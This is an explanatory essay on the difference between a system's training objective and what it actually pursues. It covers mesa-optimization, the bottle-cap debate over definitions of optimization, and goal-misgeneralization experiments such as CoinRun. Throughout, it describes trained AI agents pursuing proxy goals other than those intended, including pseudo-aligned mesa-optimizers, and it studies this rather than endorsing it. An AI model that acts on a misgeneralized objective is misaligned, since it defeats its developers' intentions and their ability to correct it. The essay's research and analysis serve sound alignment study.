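# The objective a system was optimized for and the objective it pursues

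## What is the difference between being optimized for something and pursuing it?

In machine learning, engineers choose a numerical measure of success and have an algorithm adjust a program repeatedly until it scores well on that measure, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. Most current AI systems, including chatbots and image recognizers, are built by a process like this. The measure used for a given system is usually on record, because someone had to specify it. It is much harder to tell whether the finished system is itself pursuing anything, and if so what, and people often answer that question by citing the measure the engineers chose.

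A system's *training objective* is the measure that a training process uses to select or adjust it. Its *pursued objective* is whatever the trained system steers towards when it runs, if anything.

### Training a network and running it

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of introductory lecture notes, starts with a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. The program receives a color picture of 100 by 100 pixels as a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. It is a neural network, which can be treated here as a long formula that turns those 30,000 numbers into a single number. An answer near 0 means "dog" and an answer near 1 means "cat". The formula contains many adjustable constants, called *parameters*. Before training, their values are arbitrary and the program's answers are useless.

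To improve them, someone collects photographs with correct labels and defines a *loss*, a number that grows with the network's errors. A common choice is to take the difference between answer and label for each picture, square it, halve it and add up the results. If the network returns 0.7 for a dog, whose label is 0, that picture adds 0.245 to the loss. An answer of 0.6 would add only 0.18. Since the pictures and labels stay the same, the loss depends on the parameters alone, and one can work out how it would change if any one of them moved slightly. *Gradient descent* does this for every parameter and moves each a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

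θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

Here J is the loss, θᵢ is one parameter, ∂J/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss as that parameter varies, and ε (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. If the steps are small enough, the loss must fall by roughly ε times the sum of the squared slopes. Hanada compares the procedure to finding the low point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The procedure stops where the slopes are almost zero, which is a low point but perhaps not the lowest.

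After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network takes a new photograph and outputs a number. Nobody supplies a label, so there is no error to compute, and the loss is not part of the calculation. The loss now affects the output only through the parameter values that training produced.

In *reinforcement learning*, the score comes from a *reward function*, such as a program that checks whether the answer to a math problem is correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how this works for language models. The network being trained is called the *policy*, meaning the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. The policy produces several complete attempts at a task, and the reward function gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. An update to the parameters then makes the moves in high-scoring attempts more probable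 and the moves in low-scoring attempts less probable. Like the loss, the score is used to update the parameters, and in the standard set-up the policy does not use it when acting.

### Purpose and goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard statement of the distinction. It separates what a system is optimized to do, called its purpose, from what the system optimizes for, called its goal. Every AI system has a purpose, but it has a goal only if it is an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter values, and so is a planning algorithm that compares routes. An image classifier has been optimized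 for low error, but it generally isn't an optimizer, because it turns pixels into an answer without searching through possibilities.

Mikulik, a coauthor of that paper, put the point more plainly as "optimised ≠ optimising" in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an essay based on a talk. He argues that a system optimised for some objective need not pursue any objective at all. A bottle cap, for example, pursues none. If the system does pursue something, the objective it was optimised for does not determine what. He gives humans as an example. Natural selection shaped them for replication, and they are fairly good at it, yet few of them care about replication as such. If they did, Mikulik remarks, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular. They care about things that tend to go along with replication, such as having a family or leaving a legacy.

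Mikulik thinks there is no good answer yet to whether a trained network is like the bottle cap, the human, or neither. His main claim is only that it would be premature to conclude that a trained reinforcement-learning agent is optimizing for its reward. But one of his arguments leads to a stronger conclusion, that the reward cannot be the policy's objective. It holds that nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to, and that the policy chooses each action without using the reward, which only the training algorithm uses.

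This claim seems too strong. People can pursue things they will never observe, such as a good name after death, because they have an idea of them. A policy could likewise contain a representation of its reward and use it to choose actions. Mikulik more or less grants this when he adds that, at best, the objective inside the policy will be an accurate representation of the reward. A weaker claim is still useful: a policy that pursues reward does so through something training built into its parameters, which may or may not match the reward function the engineers wrote.

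Nobody has an exact account of what "pursuing" an objective is. Internal search is the most precise candidate, but Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Mikulik treats "optimiser" as closer to a metaphor for goal-directedness, and considers a system worrying if it competently pursues a goal of its own, even if its actions aren't strictly optimal.

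### Three inferences with a premise missing

The mistake that the distinction guards against is easier to see as an argument, with S for a system and X for what the training objective measures:

> Training selected S for scoring high on X. Therefore S pursues X.

The missing premise is that selecting for a high score on X can only produce systems that pursue X, not systems that pursue nothing or something else that scored just as well.

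A trained system might well pursue exactly what its training measured, but the training objective alone does not show that it does. Showing this would require evidence from the system's behavior in revealing situations or from its internal workings.

People also reason in the reassuring direction:

> Training selected S only for scoring high on X, and X is harmless. Therefore S has no goal beyond X.

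This needs the premise that a system cannot acquire a goal that its training objective does not mention.

Mikulik gives a reason to doubt that premise. Suppose someone wants tool AI, a proposed kind of AI that answers questions or does bounded tasks without goals of its own, and so trains a mere classifier. Goal-directedness spread among animals because it helped them replicate, even though evolution had no aim of producing it. It might likewise improve a classifier's performance, in which case a powerful enough training process would produce goal-directed classifiers unintentionally. Mikulik gives no actual example, and the idea is far-fetched for a program that sorts cats from dogs. Still, the inference rules out the possibility from the loss function alone, and a harmless loss function is not enough to show that the trained system will have no goals.

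The last of the three starts from what a system does:

> S's behavior brings X about. Therefore S aims at X.

It lacks the premise that only things which aim at X bring X about.

The classifier can be optimized to sort pictures without pursuing that as a goal. When it is run over a folder of holiday pictures, it produces a well-sorted folder, but its arithmetic need not represent a well-sorted folder or compare ways of getting one. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, so behavior that maximizes some objective is not enough to show that a system is an optimizer.

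### One word for two things

The word "objective" makes this distinction easy to miss. In a machine learning paper it usually means a function, the J in the formula above, while in ordinary English it means what somebody is trying to achieve. Readers and writers can take "the model's objective is to predict the label" either way. With deployed systems, the word can also refer to the instruction a user gives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the criterion used in training, the instruction given at deployment, and the objective that describes what the deployed system does. It adds that training a system with a reward does not establish that the system maximizes that reward in use.

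The word "reward" is arguably more misleading. In reinforcement learning, it means a number used to update the agent's parameters. But a reward is ordinarily something the recipient gets and is glad to have, so a sentence about an agent "receiving reward" seems to describe a motive.

Then there is "the model tries to minimize loss", where the verb has the wrong subject. Gradient descent does the minimizing, and the model is the thing it changes. Even "minimize" is generous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the best conceivable function for a task from the best one that a given network could express, and both from the one that training actually reaches. The trained model almost surely falls short of its objective, on this account, and some images will stay misclassified however well the engineers specified the loss. (Falling short of X is also different from pursuing something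 other than X. A classifier that gets some of its pictures wrong need not have a taste for error.)

Careful practitioners often say that a model optimizes something as shorthand for saying that training does. Verma describes training runs that give a model a small reward for putting its answer in the required format and a larger one for getting the answer right. The format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Verma concludes that "the model optimizes the thing you measured, not the thing you meant". In the chapter's summary, Verma writes instead that "RL", the training procedure, optimizes what you measured, and nothing in the chapter depends on the difference.

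### When the shorthand works

Another of Verma's examples is a search agent built on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its reward combined a score for correctness with extra credit for things like basing the answer on retrieved text, and deducted points for too many searches. At one stage the training score held at about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma's remedy was to make the extra credit depend on the answer being correct. "The model optimizes what you measured" is a useful guide here because it leads one to expect this problem and look for the fault in the reward. That guidance would be the same whether the network represented its score internally or only had habits that the updates had made more probable. Talking as if the system pursued its training objective does little harm as long as the situations one cares about resemble those of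 training.

Mikulik responds to the objection that a system's inner motivation doesn't matter if training has made it perform well. He accepts this for a system that performs optimally everywhere, but replies that no one ever gets such a system. Training covers a limited sample of situations, and the system then encounters others, a difference called *distribution shift*. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that even the right loss function guarantees nothing about situations outside the training distribution.

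The cat and dog classifier shows how the shorthand fails. Hanada imagines that several of the training photographs show Siberian huskies with snow in the background. A network can lower its loss by learning that "snow means dog", and this pattern causes no errors in training as long as all the snowy pictures are of dogs. The network may well then answer "dog" for a cat in the snow, though someone who thinks of it as trying to tell cats from dogs would expect it to get that picture right. Hanada gives similar cases for a network that recognizes many animals and has learned to rely on backgrounds. It labels a cat jumping between two buildings as a bird and a cat in a swimming pool as a hippo.

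With an agent, the failure can look more purposeful. In Mikulik's thought experiment, an agent is rewarded during training for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit door is always red. The experimenter then freezes the policy and moves the agent to new mazes with blue exits and scattered red objects. The agent may still find the exit. It may break down, twitching or walking into walls, in which case there is little sense in asking what it was pursuing. Or it may go competently to the red objects in maze after maze. The hypothesis that the agent wants to reach the exit predicts only the first outcome, but the training reward fits all three equally well. Going to the door and going to the red thing were the same act in every training maze, so no amount of further training in such mazes would have distinguished them.

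Mikulik concludes that even if some reward were proven entirely safe to optimize, one would still have to ensure that the agent learned that objective and not a different one that earns the same reward in training.

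## Why is a bottle cap not trying to keep the water in?

The bottle cap example that Mikulik mentions comes from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, who credits his colleague Abram Demski with thinking of it in a conversation. Filan wanted a way to tell from a program's source code whether it does optimization, without running it. He worried that someone might train a network by reinforcement learning and deploy it without realizing that it chose its actions by optimizing some measure of its own that had so far correlated with the reward. He uses the cap to argue against a definition of optimization that would not help detect this.

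On that definition, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system did not exist or acted randomly. Filan finds versions of this definition in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist. It is appealing because it requires no theory of minds or mechanisms and gives the right answer for a chess program, whose side would win much less often if the program were absent or moved at random.

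### Taking the cap off

We can apply the definition to a cap screwed onto a bottle of water, taking the objective to be the amount of water left after a month. With the cap on, nearly all of the water stays. Without it, some evaporates, and most of the rest runs out if somebody knocks the bottle over. A cap "doing something random" is harder to picture, but Filan suggests a loose cap or one with a hole in it, and these lose water too. The objective scores much higher with the actual cap than in either comparison, so by the definition the cap is optimizing for water staying in the bottle.

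Filan thinks it is wrong to say that a bottle cap is trying to keep the water in. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the example in their introduction, say that the optimizer is the designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. Nothing in the cap compares options. Its threads grip because the plastic is stiff, and they would grip just as well if the bottle were empty.

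The definition does capture the large difference the cap makes to the water. But a thing can make a large difference without anybody having optimized it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug would.

Filan concedes that the cap is not a very compelling counterexample. Yudkowsky's version of the definition already excludes it, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap than "an optimizer" is. Filan is uncomfortable with this reason for excluding it, because a program might fall short of its objective in complicated ways that anyone with the source code could predict exactly, and it should surely still count as an optimizer. His discomfort seems justified given what he wants a definition for, since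 someone who has the source code can always describe the program mechanically. Still, he looked for a second counterexample that the simplicity criterion would not exclude.

### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's second case is his own liver. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die, earn nothing, and have a much lower bank balance. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise the balance much further. Unlike the cap, a liver has no short physical description. So it passes the test with nearly the best possible score, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance. He would rather say that it detoxifies substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion, even though he considers this a less precise account.

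As with the cap, the liver's history explains the effect. Evolution favored animals that reproduced, and an animal needs a working liver to stay alive. Staying alive also happens to be necessary for earning money.

One of Filan's readers proposed repairing the definition so that passing the test shows only that a system is *downstream* of an optimizer, meaning that some optimizer of that objective produced it. This fits the cap well. Filan agreed that the origins of his two examples were relevant, but replied that the repaired definition is still wrong. There would be no Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, so the definition would imply that an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns produced the crust.

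Another reader suggested preferring whichever objective describes the liver's behavior most simply. "Keeps the body healthy" predicts what a liver does better than "raises the bank balance", and with less explanation. This probably rules out the bank balance, but it still treats the liver as an optimizer of health, and the definition was supposed to settle whether a liver optimizes anything.

### A Go player with a champion behind him

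The cap and the liver pass the test without being optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described how a real optimizer can fail it. He borrowed the idea from an argument about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible for it.

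In Filan's version, he is playing Go fairly well. He imagines what would follow from various moves and picks the ones that make him more likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo is behind him, without his knowledge, and will take over if Filan starts playing terribly, dies or vanishes. Removing Filan or randomly rearranging his parts would therefore make his side more likely to win. By the test, he isn't optimizing for a win, and if anything he is optimizing for a loss. But choosing moves by how likely they are to win is a very clear case of optimizing.

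One commenter was unsure whether the example succeeds. If Filan only wanted his side to win, he should have given Shin the seat, so by that standard he is doing badly, and perhaps his goal is to win by himself. But Filan doesn't know Shin is there. The commenter saw this problem and gave a clearer case. A woman has spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her overwhelming but fabricated evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. Judging by effects alone, we would conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. We have to know what she believes to identify her goal correctly, so the case supports most of what Filan was arguing for.

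### Internal structure and the behavioral objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. They illustrate this with the bottle cap, which keeps the water in without running any algorithm and so isn't an optimizer. Hubinger explains on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), that they wanted this kind of definition because they were studying how likely training is to produce an optimizer. A network that searches and a network with many rules of thumb can behave identically on every training example but very differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on factors such as how simple each is internally, and one can't reason about those factors with a definition that mentions only behavior.

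The paper does allow the cap an objective of a sort. The *behavioral objective* of a system is the objective that its behavior appears to optimize. More formally, it is what perfect *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover, a method that works backwards from observed actions to a reward function that would explain them. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, including bricks, because any behavior whatever gets the top score on this one:

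1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise.

A bottle cap could be said to have the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly whether it is on a bottle or in a drawer. Knowing this objective doesn't help us predict what the cap will do, because we must already know how caps behave to say what the objective requires.

Observing a bottle cap gives no reason to prefer the objective "keep the water in", even though it looks more informative. An observer learns about an agent's objective from what it does when it could have done something else, and a cap can do only one thing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes a similar point about a stone in a maze that contains cheese. The stone can't move, so an observer can't tell whether it is doing its best to reach the cheese or behaving at random.

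Some systems that probably do little searching have behavioral objectives that are worth knowing. Hubinger's example on AXRP is OpenAI Five, a set of agents trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guesses that they consist mostly of heuristics, with no very coherent *mesa-objective* (the paper's term for the criterion a trained system uses in its own internal search). Yet their behavior is clearly directed at winning, because training selected the heuristics for winning. Hubinger warns against inferring from such behavior that a system must actually be trying to win. When Filan offers a thermostat as a simpler example, Hubinger hesitates over whether something so simple has a behavioral objective, then accepts the example.

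Looking inside a system does not easily settle the matter either. Filan describes a badly written program for getting through a maze. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and its function "my_maximizer" mistakenly finds the minimum. A reader who trusted the names would expect the program to look for the longest path, but it looks for the shortest. Hubinger answers that the program's real objective is the negative of the labeled one, and that anyone inspecting a trained network needs tools that show what its parts do. The practical problem is worse for a trained network than for Filan's program because the network's parts have no labels at all.

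### Many starting points

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied to Filan by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has manufacturing arms to help. People who wanted to get it off would probably fail. An ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. Armstrong proposed that a genuine optimizer differs from an ordinary cap by achieving its result in a much larger range of circumstances, including ones where somebody is working against it.

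In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The capped bottle doesn't do this for the target "water in the bottle", because water already inside stays there but nothing about the cap tends to bring back water that is on the floor. Filan thinks Flint's definition also correctly counts the Go player as an optimizing system, at least against a weaker opponent, since the game moves towards a win from many different positions.

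Robustness of this kind seems much closer to what people mean by "trying" than the original test does, but measuring it requires some way of counting circumstances. A boulder stays put through storms that would send a person running for shelter, so on some ways of weighting the possibilities, a boulder is better than a person at remaining where it is. A ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom from wherever it is released. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent (2026)*, a study of lifelike patterns in a simulation named Lenia, discusses a similar proposal by Heylighen. On this proposal, a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances fail to push it out of the region from which it returns to the same end state. The paper suggests that balls in bowls and more complicated systems might lie on a single spectrum, but leaves open whether the geometry of such regions is enough for a general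 measure of goal-directedness.

Kenton and colleagues object instead that Flint's definition doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment. This matters for a trained network. If a company keeps software working by correcting its mistakes, the company and software together may reliably return to their target while the software itself contributes no more steering than a bottle cap does.

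### Whether "optimizer" is only a description

One commenter gave Filan a more radical reply, that optimizers exist only in the minds of the people describing them, and compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water. Bubbles appear, travel towards lower pressure, grow, split and vanish at the surface, much as bacteria move towards food, grow and divide. The commenter thought bubbles don't strike us as agents because we understand the physics and can make more whenever we like. Filan answered that he can understand certain optimization algorithms down to the physical level and reproduce them at will, and they still seem to him to be optimizing.

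Rajcic and Søgaard defend a more careful position of this type. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that measuring it shows only how well some formal model fits a system. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and we can rarely distinguish all of these by observation. They don't expect inspecting a system's internals to help much, because very different mechanisms could implement the same goal.

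To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals because the experiment treats the task a network was trained on as its goal, an assumption that the bottle cap example gives us reason to doubt. Small classifiers like these have no goals under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, so the experiment could not have detected any.

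Their argument about the mouse is stronger, and some vagueness about goals may well be unavoidable, but accepting that wouldn't mean the cap is trying to keep the water in. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that describing a system as having a goal is legitimate when the description predicts well. Someone who thought a cap was trying to keep the water in would wrongly expect it to respond to a crack in the bottle.

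### Definitions proposed since

In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that its main contribution was the question of what definition of optimization avoids these counterexamples and preferably lets people check a system's mechanism without running it. To the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs (2022)* is one later attempt that comes close to what he asked for. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a mathematical model of choosing actions when only part of the situation is visible. The proposal takes a description of a machine's internal dynamics and looks for a consistent way to read its internal states as beliefs about such a problem and its outputs as solutions to it. It ignores how the machine came about, so a designer's intentions can't affect the result. But even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent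 interpretation in which it influences hidden parts of its surroundings, so such an interpretation may exist without the machine steering anything.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. There is ice, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. Its chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is

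0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and its chance if it chooses left is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left. The rock in the pipe fails this test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat also fails the test, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. The same reasoning applies to a cap and its designer. They say it also applies to most reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because its parameters no longer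 change.

This definition handles the cap better than the original test does, but it isn't quite what Filan wanted, because it can't be applied just by reading the source code. It requires experiments that change the world and let the system detect the change. The verdict on finished policies also needs qualifying, since a network with fixed parameters can still respond to a change if its input contains information about it.

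### Whether a network is like the cap

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a network of this sort. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. They also trained *probes*, small models that predict specific information from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map and these plans.

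Nothing comparable is true of a bottle cap. But the results still don't show what the model pursues. The goal came from the prompt, and recovering a plan with a probe does not show that the model found the plan by searching. Its behavior was also inconsistent. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems like this.

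In 2021, Filan asked Hubinger how often trained networks were optimizers in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most were not. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of research on the internal workings of networks, says the general difficulty is that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, and that methods for explaining the result have lagged behind what models can do.

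The bottle cap is a counterexample to the claim that anything optimized for X must itself pursue X. But it gives no reason to think that a particular network is like a cap.

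## How can a trained system come to have an objective of its own?

A neural network, unlike a bottle cap, might contain something that compares options. Networks can carry out many kinds of computation, including predicting where various plans would lead and picking the one that leads to a particular result. Hubinger and colleagues consider the possibility that training produces such a network because planning helps with the task, even though no one intended it.

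If the trained network is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. The *base optimizer* is the training process, usually some form of gradient descent, which searches through parameter values. The *mesa-optimizer* is the trained network, which searches through actions or plans. (The prefix "mesa" is the opposite of "meta" and indicates that this optimizer works one level below another.) The base optimizer's criterion is the *base objective*, another name for the training objective. In reinforcement learning, it is generally the expected return, the total reward a policy earns on average. The network searches by its own criterion, the *mesa-objective*. Training may also produce a network that does no searching and has no mesa-objective, so Hubinger and colleagues use *learned algorithm* as a neutral term for whatever training produces.

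Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to refer to a whole network when the algorithm it runs is a search. They warn against taking the term to mean a small agent inside the network.

The base objective plays no direct part when a finished network runs, so a mesa-optimizer's behavior follows its mesa-objective, the objective it uses to rank its options. Training produced this objective without a programmer writing it down, and it survived because networks that used it scored well on the training examples. On similar examples, the network should do well by both objectives. On very different ones, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep doing well by the mesa-objective, because it uses that objective to compute its actions, but its score on the base objective could be arbitrarily bad.

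*Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

### When training would favor search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on it to search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more attractive as a task becomes more varied, and they sketch this with a small model. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates still under consideration. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself, whenever it runs, costs f(x) bits. The base optimizer spends the rest on tuning the network's habits, and has to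 spread this over all N situations. The optimization applied to each situation is therefore

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose that building each bit of search into a system uses up 20 bits that could have gone to tuning its habits. With 10 situations, each situation loses 2 bits of tuning and gains 1 bit of search, so tuned habits work better. With 1,000 situations, each loses only 0.02 bits of tuning and still gains 1 bit of search, so search works better. This is because habits have to be prepared in advance for every situation, while search only has to run in the situation the system actually meets.

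Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The assumption that most favors search is probably that the situations have nothing in common. In chess, though, not leaving the queen where a pawn can take it is a good habit in an enormous number of positions, so training that instills the habit once improves play in many situations.

They give several other conditions that affect whether training produces a search procedure. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure can store complicated behavior compactly. Describing a method for solving mazes takes less space than listing every turn in a long maze, so a strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could produce a maze-solver even if the training set contained only one maze. Large networks, and networks with memory that can save intermediate results, have more room for such a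 procedure. Tasks that involve predicting people might also favor it, since people plan, and a network that can model their planning may be able to reuse the same computation to plan for itself. A penalty on computing time discourages search because it rewards answers worked out in advance. Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search algorithm, because it moves in small steps that each improve the score, and half of a search algorithm may not improve it.

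All of this was theory in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and they deliberately gave no example. But they made a guess that researchers could later check, which was that if a network without a built-in search ever learned to play chess well, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

### Two objectives with the same score

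Their example of a mismatch is the maze with red doors that Mikulik also uses. The base objective gives 1 if the agent reaches a door, an alternative objective gives 1 if the agent reaches something red, and both give 0 otherwise.

| Mazes | What the agent reaches | "Reach a door" | "Reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| New | A blue door | 1 | 0 |
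| New | A red object | 0 | 1 |
| New | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two scores differ only in the new mazes. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective keeps agreeing with the base objective in new situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree only on the training data. They consider pseudo-alignment potentially dangerous because an agent that heads for red objects in the new mazes still navigates well. An agent that walked into walls would be useless, but it would also be unlikely to reach the wrong place.

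### Selecting for reward

Many people would expect a trained system to pursue what its reward measures, because training selects for reward. Filan put a version of this argument to Hubinger on the AXRP podcast. Filan's reasoning was that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior, and the behavior that does best by an objective is behavior that optimizes it, so we should at least expect networks that behave as if they were optimizing the training objective.

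The argument gets stronger as training gets longer and more varied. A network that relies on redness loses reward when some doors are blue, and one that relies on rectangles loses reward when the maze has windows. Each loss pushes the parameters away from that substitute, and after enough varied training, only policies that respond to doors should still earn full reward.

This is right about every substitute that training penalizes. But selection can act only on differences in score, so selecting for X selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies X in training. Hubinger replied to Filan that the objective can't be identified from behavior on the training examples, as with the red doors. When several policies are equally successful, which one training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network design and a training method to arrive at some solutions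 rather than others.

Filan asked why not train the system on the situations it will encounter in use. Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, if only because the date advances. He doesn't think continued training during use avoids the problem either, because the system still has to act on each new case before anyone can correct it. He is most worried about actions too harmful to correct afterwards.

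*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it than when trained on the true reward itself. The proxy may give more frequent feedback or depend on features that are easier to learn. In that case, a training process that selects for performance might favor a system that pursues the proxy.

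Some people doubt that "selection" is the right word here. The essay *Optimisation* contrasts systems whose behavior is guided by predictions about how to reach an outcome with systems whose behavior some process selected because it reached that outcome, and it classes gradient descent as selection. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no population of candidates and no culling. Another replied that one can see it as using the slope of the loss to choose among all the small steps available. The case against the selection argument seems to hold under either description, because a slope computed from the training examples carries no more information about blue doors than a cull based on those examples would.

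### What evolution shows

Mikulik's real case is evolution, in which long selection for replication produced people who care about other things. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes passed on by its offspring and its relatives. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer. Most of what it produced, such as plants, follows heuristics and isn't trying to achieve anything. Human brains search through plans, so on this account they are mesa-optimizers. People can do things that evolution never had the chance to select for or against, and *Optimisation* gives the examples of using contraceptives and eating enough ice cream to cause heart problems.

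This counterexample is enough to refute the claim that selecting for X must produce something that pursues X, but it is a much weaker guide to what will happen with neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

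Evolution changes a brain only indirectly, by changing the DNA that helps to build it, while gradient descent adjusts each of a network's parameters directly. Hubinger and colleagues think that DNA's limited capacity creates pressure for compact solutions and so might have favored search. If so, ordinary deep learning lacks one of the pressures that helped to produce human planning. Our ancestors also could hardly have made gene frequency their goal, because they had no concept of a gene, whereas a network might well have a concept of the quantity measured in its training, particularly if its training data includes text about machine learning.

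Another difference is that evolution has no explicit objective function. What counts as fit depends on the environment and the rest of the population, and it can change in a cycle, as it does with the throat colors of side-blotched lizards. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as having an explicitly represented objective, so by their definition evolution arguably isn't one. This matters little to the argument, which requires only a process that consistently favors one thing and a product that aims at another. A program that made the same parameter updates as gradient descent without ever computing the loss would produce the same network.

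We also can't use the analogy to estimate how often this happens. Humans are one case, or one of a handful if we count other animals that plan, and a mismatch in one case is compatible with almost any rate of mismatch among trained networks. We need experiments on networks to estimate that rate.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of what they call *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers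 put it in a random accessible place.

The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels.

The agent still picked up many coins. An agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen to an agent that couldn't see it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later rerun in which a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent that couldn't see it. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than an interest in coins.

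Langosco and colleagues also examined the two components that their method trains, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Neither component had learned about coins. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to go right, even though both had trained on the same levels with the same reward.

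Another of their experiments resembled the red-door maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Nothing in the training reward favored color over shape, so the preference presumably came from the inductive biases of the network and the training method.

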